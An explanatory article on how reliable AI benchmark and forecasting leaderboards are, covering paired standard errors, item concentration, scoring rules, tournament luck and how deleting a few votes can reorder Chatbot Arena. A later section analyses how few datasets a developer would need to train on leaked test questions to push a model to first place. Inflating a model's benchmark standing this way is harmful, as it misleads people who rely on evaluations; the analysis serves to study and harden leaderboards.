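# When a handful of items decide an AI evaluation leaderboard

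## How item results become a ranking

An AI benchmark is a set of test items that evaluators give to AI systems to compare them. An item is anything that receives one score, such as an exam question, a bug to repair in a software project, or a forecast of whether some event will happen. On preference leaderboards, where people read two answers and pick the better one, each vote is an item. Evaluators combine the item scores into one number per system, usually a plain average, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by that number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that developers often print the highest number in bold without necessarily testing whether chance could explain the lead.

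An average score doesn't show how the ranking came about. Two systems can end up a point apart because one is slightly better on almost every item, or because they tie on almost every item and differ on only a handful. Item concentration is the degree to which a few items account for most of the difference between two systems, or most of the variance in a score, and it takes only simple arithmetic to calculate.

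### From one item to an average

On a coding benchmark, a system normally gets 1 for a task it solves and 0 for a task it fails, so its average is the share of tasks solved. Forecasts need a finer scale because a forecaster gives a probability rather than an answer. Two scoring rules are common, and under both, forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

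The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score below zero. A forecaster who gave 0% to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus illustrates the penalty for overconfidence with a move from 99% to 99.9%, which gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the lowest possible score on any one question is about −6.9. On a single item, two forecasters can therefore differ by at most 1 under the Brier score and by nearly 7 under the log score with those limits.

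Some headline numbers are not averages of item scores. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, displays a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the mean Brier score, as a percentage. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, points out that the index ranks systems in the same order as the Brier score. Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103 become 70.6% and 67.9%. But because the square root is taken after averaging, anyone who wants to divide the gap between two systems among the questions has to use the 0.017 difference in Brier scores rather than the 2.7-point difference in the index.

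### The gap as an average of differences

The gap between two systems is the difference between their aggregate scores. When both have attempted the same n items and the aggregate is a plain average, the gap is also the average of the item-by-item differences:

gap = (1/n) × Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = A's score on item i − B's score on item i

An item on which A and B score the same has dᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the gap, whether both passed or both failed. Difficulty that affects everyone equally also cancels out. If a hard question lowers every forecaster's score by 0.3 points, the difference between any two forecasters stays the same. Metaculus's Peer score is based on such differences. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so if an outcome surprises all forecasters equally, each gets zero.

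The cancelling works only if both systems were tested on the item. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench ranked forecasters by ordinary Brier scores while they all predicted the same questions. Once forecasters had answered different sets, a good average could reflect easier questions, so the team switched to a score that adjusts for each question's difficulty.

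Now take two invented systems on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. A solves 396 and B solves 392.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 374 | 22 | 396 |
| A fails | 18 | 86 | 104 |
| Total | 392 | 108 | 500 |

The 374 tasks that both systems solve and the 86 that neither solves do not affect the order. The other 40 are discordant items, which only one system solves. A solves 22 of them and B solves 18, so A leads by (22 − 18)/500, or 0.8 percentage points.

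How far to trust it depends on what the benchmark is for. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen population, since what people usually want to know is how good a system is at that kind of task, and not how it did on these 500. A different draw would have given a different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of that wobble, and for a paired comparison it comes straight from the differences:

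standard error = √( Σ (dᵢ − gap)² ) / n

In the example, dᵢ is +1 on 22 tasks, −1 on 18 and 0 on the other 460. The sum under the root is 39.97, so the standard error is √39.97 / 500, or 1.26 points. (Miller's version divides by n − 1 at one step and gives 1.27.) In whole tasks, A leads by 4, and the standard error is about 6.3, the square root of the number of discordant tasks (40). The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from B ahead by 1.7 points to A ahead by 3.3.

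Someone who had only the two totals, 79.2% and 78.4%, would have to treat them as results from separate exams. That gives a standard error of 2.58 points for the gap, about twice the paired standard error. Pairing reduces the error because systems tend to do badly on the same items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. If the two systems' scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the gap.

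A and B's results are more alike than those of most pairs, with a correlation of 0.76. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 coding tasks. As a rule of thumb, the paper found that the standard error of a paired gap is roughly the standard error of one system's own score. For a score of 79% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 82 discordant tasks, compared with 40 for A and B. A 0.8-point lead between two typical systems of this strength would therefore be even weaker evidence than it is in this invented example.

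Even under the favorable assumptions, a 0.8-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If A and B were equally likely to win each of the 40 discordant tasks, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 18 would occur about 64% of the time. The split would have to reach 27 to 13 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. With this level of disagreement, Miller's sample-size formula shows that an evaluator would need about 9,800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.8 points.

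In *evalci*, a paper that presents a software library for statistical significance tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, five were statistically significant and three were not, after correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) expresses the same uncertainty in terms of rank. It distinguishes the leaderboard order from the true order, which ranks models by average score over the whole task population. For each model, it defines the probability of landing at each rank if the same number of tasks were drawn again. If A's true lead over B were exactly the observed 0.8 points, B would rank ahead of A on about one in four new sets of 500 tasks.

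### Measuring concentration

A standard error does not show how many items a gap rests on. Three simple measures do, each from its own angle.

One measure is the sum of the k largest differences in the leader's favor, divided by the sum of all the differences. For A, one task accounts for 25% of the gap, four tasks for 100%, and all 22 for 550%. Shares above 100% are normal because the gap is what remains after subtracting the 18 tasks that favor B from the 22 that favor A.

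Another measure is the smallest number of tasks whose removal reverses the order. Removing 5 of the 22 tasks that only A solved leaves A with 391 and B with 392 out of 495, so removing 1% of the benchmark changes the leader. That makes the lead sound more fragile than it is. On pass/fail items, the number is always the lead in tasks plus one, provided the trailing system solved at least one task that the leader didn't, so it adds no information beyond the lead itself. It also describes a worst case, in which somebody picks the tasks knowing the results. Removing five tasks at random would put B ahead about once in ten million tries.

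The effective item count is the squared sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the squared differences:

effective item count = (Σ |dᵢ|)² / Σ dᵢ²

Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament where a few hold most of the seats. For A and B, the formula gives 40²/40 = 40. With pass/fail scoring, the result always equals the number of discordant items because each counts equally. With graded scores, it can be far lower than the number of items on which two systems differ.

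A leaderboard's scoring rule affects whether one item can decide it. Suppose forecasters C and D each answer 50 yes/no questions. On 49 of them, C gives 90% to the actual outcome and D gives 95%. On the last one both are wrong, but C gives the actual outcome 10% and D gives it only 0.1%, the Metaculus minimum. Under the log score, C wins. D loses 4.6 points relative to C on the last question and gains only 2.6 on the other 49 combined, and the effective item count is 2.5. Under the Brier score, the same forecasts put D first. The last question still weighs more than any other, but 24 questions would have to be removed to put C ahead.

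Concentration is not a fault in itself. Suppose that E and F both solve the 480 easy tasks in a set of 500, as we would expect of two strong systems. Of the 20 hard tasks, E solves 18 and F solves 3, and E's 18 include F's 3. The 3-point gap comes from 15 tasks, far fewer than the 40 between A and B, but it is much better evidence. If each of those 15 tasks were decided by a coin toss, all of them would favor the same system about 6 times in 100,000. Removing tasks can never put F ahead, because E solves every task that F solves.

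| Comparison | Leader | Largest item's share of the gap | Smallest reversing deletion | Effective item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, 500 tasks | A | 25% | 5 tasks | 40 |
| C and D, 50 questions, log score | C | 235% | 1 question | 2.5 |
| C and D, 50 questions, Brier score | D | 4% | 24 questions | 8.1 |
| E and F, 500 tasks, 20 of them hard | E | 7% | none exists | 15 |

E and F differ from A and B because the few items all give results in the same direction. Statisticians who study tests call the general property item discrimination, meaning how sharply success on an item separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

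Wang considers the extreme case of a model that solves an important open problem. Nobody would object that the sample size was one, because the chance of solving it by luck was close to zero. Wang does not think this excuses small benchmarks. Problems that hard mostly yield failures, which don't help rank the systems, and once systems begin to solve some of them, the ordinary statistical standard applies again. Wang also observes that a human examiner learns a lot from watching how a candidate works through one hard problem, while a benchmark usually records only pass or fail. That seems right, and it suggests that when 15 tasks decide a ranking, somebody should read the attempts at those tasks.

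### Three sources of instability

Close rankings can change even when the systems have not improved, if the test uses different items, is run again, or is run in a different way. Each cause requires different evidence, and people often confuse the three.

Item-sampling variance is how much a score would change if the benchmark's builders had drawn other items of the same kind. It exists even for models that always give the same answer to the same question. In an example of Wang's, two such models get 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions right. Each model's score still has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions, so a difference of 2 means little.

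Related items make this worse. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller found that accounting for this clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 0.44 to 1.34. If the 15 tasks that separate E from F all came from one software project, they would provide much less evidence than 15 unrelated tasks.

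Changing a benchmark's items usually leaves the overall ranking largely intact. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five benchmarks using only items that gave no model family an unexpected advantage. The rank correlations between the new and old rankings were between 0.900 and 0.948, where 1 means an identical order. However, the order of individual near-tied models did depend on which items were included.

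Seed variance, or run-to-run variance, is how much a score changes when the same system repeats the same items under the same settings. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a system may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A single run cannot show how much of the gap between two systems comes from this variance. Two explanations are consistent with the results for A and B. The first is that each system gets the same result on a task every time, so A always solves 22 tasks that B fails, B always solves 18 that A fails, and A leads by 4 in every repetition. The second is that the systems are identical. Both always solve 354 tasks, never solve 66, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 80. On average, two such systems would both solve 374 tasks, both fail 86 and disagree on 40, as in the table, and B would lead in nearly half of the repetitions.

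The seed variance and the item-sampling variance add up, and a standard error from a single run already includes both, so the 1.26 points for A and B accounts for both. Averaging each item over K runs divides the seed variance by K but doesn't change the item-sampling variance. Wang finds that the seed variance is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons, which makes repeated runs worth the extra compute.

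The remaining source, which that calculation leaves out, is the harness, meaning the evaluation code and settings that present items and read answers. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, kept 3,679 multiple-choice items and the models' weights fixed, and had the models always choose the most likely next word to remove randomness. Only the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of reading the answer varied, across 26 combinations that an honest evaluator could defend. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the combination.

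Agents also have a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that a row on an agent leaderboard describes a whole configuration, including the tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget, and that readers are wrong to credit the result to the model alone.

A standard error from a single configuration doesn't account for the harness's effect on the gap. A bootstrap doesn't either, because it redraws items from results that the evaluators have already recorded. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error for A and B would shrink to about 0.28 points, but any part of the gap that came from the harness would remain.

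## What theory predicts about luck and outlying items

On a coding benchmark, nobody can beat a system that solves every task. But in forecasting, chance helps decide which answers turn out to be right. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 90% chance still looks wrong one time in ten. Anyone can calculate how much luck this adds to a ranking, and which questions add the most, before looking at a leaderboard.

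### The cost of a confident miss

Suppose one forecaster gives a likely event a 99% chance and another gives it 90%. The first scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't.

| | Advantage of 99% after a hit | Cost of 99% after a miss | Hits that offset one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 | ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303 | about 24 |
| Brier score | 0.10² − 0.01² = 0.0099 | 0.99² − 0.90² = 0.1701 | about 17 |

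If the two disagreed in this way on all 100 questions of a contest, the 99% forecaster would win with up to three misses under the log score and up to five under the Brier score. Such a contest is a fairly reliable test. If 90% is the right probability, we'd expect ten misses, and the 99% forecaster would win less than 1% of the time under the log score and about 6% under the Brier score.

The test is much worse at identifying the better forecaster if the two give identical forecasts on 90 questions and disagree only on the other ten. A single miss among those ten puts the 99% forecaster behind under either rule, because nine hits can't make up for it. The overconfident forecaster wins 35% of the time if 90% is right, because all ten events happen that often, and the better forecaster loses about 10% of the time if 99% is right, because at least one event fails to happen.

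The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares them by a second derivative that determines the average penalty for a small forecasting error. This derivative is 2 at every probability p for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. The latter is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so the log score penalizes the same small error about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%.

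Under the Brier score, uncertain questions tend to decide the ranking instead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125 overall. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip average from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with an overall average of about 0.10. That ranking is wrong for anyone who cares mainly about rare disasters. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, explicitly exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their case for squared error.

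The log score has its own weakness, because errors in the answer key can lower a forecaster's score dramatically. Paleka and colleagues model a contest in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the organizers resolve a random share η of the questions wrongly. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability then does better by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that value. The best limits are about 2% and 98% when 1% of resolutions are wrong, and about 9% and 91% when 5% are wrong.

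How a few questions are resolved can also change who wins prizes. The blog Astral Codex Ten ran a contest with 508 entrants and 71 yes/no questions about 2022, using a log score. After the organizers had announced the prizes, a participant pointed out flaws in how they had resolved some questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports that the corrections changed third, fourth and fifth place, and moved a few very confident forecasters up or down by a few dozen places.

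### The prediction tournament paradox

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's expected total has two parts:

expected total = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the true probability of event i and qᵢ is the forecast. The first part is the same for everyone. The second measures inaccuracy, so the most accurate forecaster has the best expected score. But Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the winner of a large contest may not be likely to be one of the most accurate forecasters.

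Take 100 questions on which every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25.0, whatever happens. A less accurate rival says 40% or 60% at random. Each of the rival's forecasts scores 0.16 if it leans the right way and 0.36 if it leans the wrong way, so the rival's total averages 26 with a standard deviation of about 1. Aldous puts the rival's chance of beating the perfect forecaster at around 15%. (Counting exactly, the rival needs at least 56 lucky guesses, which happens 13.6% of the time, and ties with 55 another 4.8% of the time.)

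One such rival is unlikely to beat the perfect forecaster, but if ten guess independently, at least one of them will about 77% of the time.

Aldous also simulated contests on events with true probabilities from 5% to 95%, with 300 entrants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won. The best entrants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, as if they were a single entrant. The less accurate entrants strayed from the true probabilities in many directions, and some happened to stray toward what actually occurred.

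The paradox depends on the field of entrants. When Aldous increased the forecasters' errors to between 15 and 45 points, accurate forecasters won more often than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than one might guess. Head-to-head comparisons identified the better forecaster much more reliably than first place did. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller than a rival's beat that rival about three times in four. The winner is therefore unlikely to be the best forecaster when the field is large, several entrants are close to the true probabilities, and the contest has only about 100 uncertain questions.

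*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a more reassuring result. If everyone forecasts honestly, the number of questions needed to find a top forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 would roughly triple it. But the number can be large even with few entrants if the best forecasters are close in skill.

Results from repeated contests suggest a mixture of skill and luck. The data-science platform Kaggle runs a yearly contest to forecast American college basketball. According to *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* (2020), the model that won in 2019 would have finished 349th of 934 in 2018 and 88th of 441 in 2017. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the 15 best forecasters in the Astral Codex Ten contest entered again the next year and averaged the 88th percentile, well above the median but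 far from the top of a field of thousands.

If the true probability of an event is 50%, a forecast of 60% is almost as likely to help the forecaster's score as to hurt it. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where a mistake usually loses points and rarely helps. Coding and exam benchmarks are closer to sport in this respect, since a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. Luck on these benchmarks comes from the choice of items and from run-to-run variance.

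### How large a gap luck can produce

MacKay derives a limit that needs no knowledge of the true probabilities. If two forecasters say q and q′, their Brier scores on one question differ by

(X − q)² − (X − q′)² = (q − q′)(q + q′ − 2X)

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only X is random. Its variance is p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference is 4p(1 − p)(q − q′)². Nobody knows p, but 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. For the average over N independent questions, this gives

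standard deviation of the gap ≤ d / √N

where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, the limit is 0.01. The usual standard of two standard deviations then requires a gap above 0.02 in mean Brier score.

That is a demanding standard, because real differences in skill produce small gaps. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other is typically off by d = 0.1, the expected gap is only d², or 0.01. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. The skill part of the gap shrinks with d² while the luck part shrinks only with d, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. At d = 0.05, reducing the worse forecaster's chance of winning to 2% would take 1,600 questions.

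The formula also shows that luck is concentrated in the questions where forecasters disagree most, because each question contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of the disagreement. Suppose two forecasters differ by 5 points on 90 questions and by 50 points on 10. If all the events are equally uncertain, those 10 questions supply 92% of the variance.

Unlike the paired standard error that Miller recommends, the bound leaves out item-sampling variance. It treats the questions as fixed and accounts only for how else the events might have turned out. A gap below the bound is weak evidence of skill, and even a larger gap could reflect the choice of questions.

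MacKay tried the rule on football forecasting contests in the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002. If forecasts typically differ by 0.1, a lead that small would need about 10,000 yes/no questions to reach two standard deviations. In the two tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first from third, and MacKay concludes that the winner was probably lucky both times. The contests could rank the top 15 to 20 forecasters only to within three to five places.

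For the log score, the same derivation gives a limit of L / (2√N), where L is the root-mean-square difference in log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). Log odds are unbounded, so one extreme forecast can make the limit arbitrarily large. The department switched to log scores after 2014. Some players then gave forecasts of 0% or 100% toward the end of the tournament and finished with a score of minus infinity, which good forecasts on other questions can't offset. Capping how extreme a forecast can be, as Metaculus does, prevents infinite scores.

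### Gambling for rank

The Brier and log scores reward honesty only if forecasters want the best average score, and a prize for the top few places gives them a different goal. In the earlier example of 100 coin-flip questions, suppose a prize goes to anyone who scores 24 or lower. An honest forecaster always scores 25 and never wins. Choosing 40% or 60% at random on each question makes the average score one point worse but wins the prize 2.8% of the time.

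Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecasting contest with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker once the contest had about ten questions.

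Another of their simulations had ten yes/no questions and several types of forecaster. Skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and answered it 0% or 100% at random reached the top five more often than any other group. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached it least often, even less often than unskilled ones.

Some forecasters are deliberately overconfident to improve their chances of winning. The winner of the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest thought that others were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also move inflation and asset prices. They therefore gave higher probabilities on those related questions than each warranted on its own, "since last place was no worse than second." The entrant who came eighth also admitted to being overconfident on purpose.

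A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, which is to hedge. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a leader who knows the true probabilities while everyone else says 50%. If the likelier outcome of each event has a 90% chance, the leader wins with honest forecasts whenever more than 70% of the likelier outcomes occur, and with forecasts of 70% whenever more than 60% occur. Hedging can therefore only help the leader's chances of first place. In 2010, MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts to protect a lead with a few games left.

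Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to report dishonestly remains no matter how many events the contest has, which contradicts the common belief that honesty is best in the long run. But the benefit can be tiny. In 100 such events, the likelier outcome would almost always occur at least 70 times. They also conjecture that the best forecaster still wins given enough events, even if nobody reports honestly.

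This can matter even if language models aren't trying to win. Paleka and colleagues point out that if evaluators test many models with different biases, the top model may have ranked first because its overconfident bets happened to be right, so its score probably overstates its skill (the winner's curse). They say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, since the models' forecasts on related questions often contradict each other.

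### When questions share a cause

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent. Aldous also assumes that different forecasters make independent errors, which probably exaggerates the paradox. Forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them err toward the outcome by luck.

Correlated questions have the opposite effect, which can be large. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, N questions carry only as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 questions carry about as much information as nine independent ones. MacKay's threshold for forecasts that differ by 0.1 rises from 0.02 to about 0.066, and adding more questions with the same correlation could not bring it below 0.063. Score differences are correlated in this way when one forecaster consistently leans toward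 the same underlying event, such as one party winning an election. If the leanings point in different directions, much of the correlation cancels out.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a good forecaster almost always loses. A hidden fair coin flip sets the chance of heads on all later flips to either 2/3 or 1/3. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a calibrated forecaster says 1/2. The table shows their expected log scores per flip.

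| Forecast | If heads has a 2/3 chance | If heads has a 1/3 chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score, but once the hidden coin has landed, one of the two gamblers always has a better expected score. The calibrated forecaster wins about 14% of the time with ten flips and about 4% with 100. More questions would help the better forecaster if they were independent, but these are not, so adding more only makes it clearer which gambler guessed right.

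Paleka and colleagues give the real-world example of a model that, in September 2024, forecasts American politics and economics for 2025. Many of those questions depended on who won the presidential election. A good forecaster would average over both possible winners, but one that assumed a particular result would have had a good chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions, so that the same election affects only one period.

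## Deleting votes, items or datasets to see whether the leader changes

Anyone with a leaderboard's item-by-item results can remove some items, recalculate the scores and see whether the same system still leads. The worst case is easy to find on a pass/fail benchmark, where the fewest deletions that can put the runner-up ahead is the leader's margin in tasks plus one. It is harder to find on a preference leaderboard because some votes affect the ranking far more than others.

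### How pairwise votes become scores

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known preference leaderboard, people enter their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The share of votes that a model wins would be a poor score, since some models face weaker opponents than others. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

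P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model one unit ahead wins 73% of the time. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss as two matches and each tie as one win and one loss.

The fitted scores make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so upsets affect the scores much more than expected results do. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win puts it 0.05 wins above expectation and a loss puts it 0.95 below, so one loss to the weak model cancels out 19 wins against it.

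### Finding the votes that matter most

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal changes the leader. They couldn't try every set because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026).

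Their method estimates the effect of each vote separately, without refitting the scores each time:

change in the scores after deleting vote n ≈ −H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

Here yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is its chance of winning under the fitted scores. The vector xₙ records which two models were compared, and the matrix H reflects how precisely all the votes together determine the scores. The method then takes two closely ranked models, sorts the votes by their effect on the gap between their scores, deletes the votes that most favor the leader, and refits all the scores without them. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

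Because of the final refit, every reversal that the method reports is real. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose deletion would also cause a reversal, since several votes may have a large effect together even if none of them stands out alone. The reported counts are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of deletions needed for a reversal.

### Results for each leaderboard

Huang and colleagues tested five families of AI leaderboards and, for comparison, two sports.

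| Data | Judges | Comparisons | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web apps) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
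| MT-bench (multi-turn questions) | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench (multi-turn questions) | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. The two decisive votes were losses by the runner-up, GPT-4-0125-preview, to much weaker models. In one case the user had asked how to package Python classes for installation, and in the other for C++ projects that a student could put on a CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it strongly preferred the runner-up's answer each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

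On the same leaderboard, removing one vote changed which models were in the top ten, and removing three changed the top five. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

The main cause appears to be the narrow margin between the top two models. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the runner-up, changing first place took 38 deletions. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which is about 30 times as many as with all the models included but still only around 0.1% of the votes.

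MT-bench held up best, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench also passed the 1% test when AI models did the judging. It also compares only six models, which leaves fewer chances for a near-tie at the top, so we can't tell from the study whether better questions or wider gaps between models explain the result.

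The comparison of human and AI judges was inconclusive too. On Chatbot Arena, first place was more fragile with human votes, but the top three was slightly more fragile with AI votes. On MT-bench, the AI-judged rankings were more fragile at every cutoff tested. The human and AI datasets contain different numbers of comparisons and may have different margins, so these results are weak evidence about which kind of judge is more reliable.

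Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise on mostly the same data. They also needed 9 deletions for the AI-judged Chatbot Arena data, 92 for the human-judged MT-bench data and 6 for tennis. But they needed 5 deletions rather than 2 for the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, and 179 rather than 18 for WebDev Arena. Both teams used approximate searches and may have treated ties differently, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

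Reversing votes instead of deleting them usually took about half as many changes. Three reversed votes were enough to change the leader of Chatbot Arena.

Leaderboards sometimes delete data on a much larger scale when they retire a model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6% of votes that involved it. Of the other 63 models, 28 changed places, one by ten positions. On MT-bench, removing the most influential model deleted 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the other models.

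### Raising scores on whole datasets

Many benchmarks combine several datasets, and a developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions from a few of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many datasets this would take. They used social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, and treated datasets as voters and models as the candidates they rank. Training a model on a dataset's test questions then corresponds to bribing a voter to rank that candidate higher.

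They compared four rules for combining the datasets:

- The mean ranks models by their average score.
- The median ranks them by their middle score, so a model needs a high score on about half the datasets.
- Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the datasets.
- The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

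When a leaderboard ranks models by mean score, the way to reach first place by training on the fewest datasets is to pick those where the model has the most room to improve. A model that trails the leader by an average of 2 points over 57 datasets needs 114 more points in total to catch up. If its three worst scores are 45%, 50% and 60%, raising the first two to 100% adds only 105 points, but raising all three adds 145 and puts the model first.

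Leading on the median takes a different strategy, because raising a score further doesn't help once it exceeds the best rival's median. Under the mean win rate, a huge improvement on one dataset counts no more than narrowly beating every other model there, so the model has to improve on many datasets.

Gordienko and colleagues applied the rules to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. For each model, they found the smallest number of datasets on which a perfect score would put it first. The table shows the median result for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores.

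| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Models near the top need perfect scores on fewer datasets to reach first place because they trail the leader by less, even though they also have less room to improve on each dataset. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the one already in first place, could be first under the mean with perfect scores on five subjects or fewer. Under pairwise majority and the mean win rate, only the existing leader could.

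These numbers apply if training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. In practice, training on leaked test questions may raise the score by less and may lower scores on other tasks, so a developer would probably need more datasets.

The mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to rig, but adding or removing a model can change the order of the others. A model can also pass many models with similar scores by gaining a fraction of a point. HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results the study used, switched to mean scores on a 2025 leaderboard because of both problems.

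### A contest with 11 scenarios

A test that deletes 1% of the data is uninformative for a very small benchmark. One percent of the tennis data is only two matches, and 1% of 11 items is less than one item.

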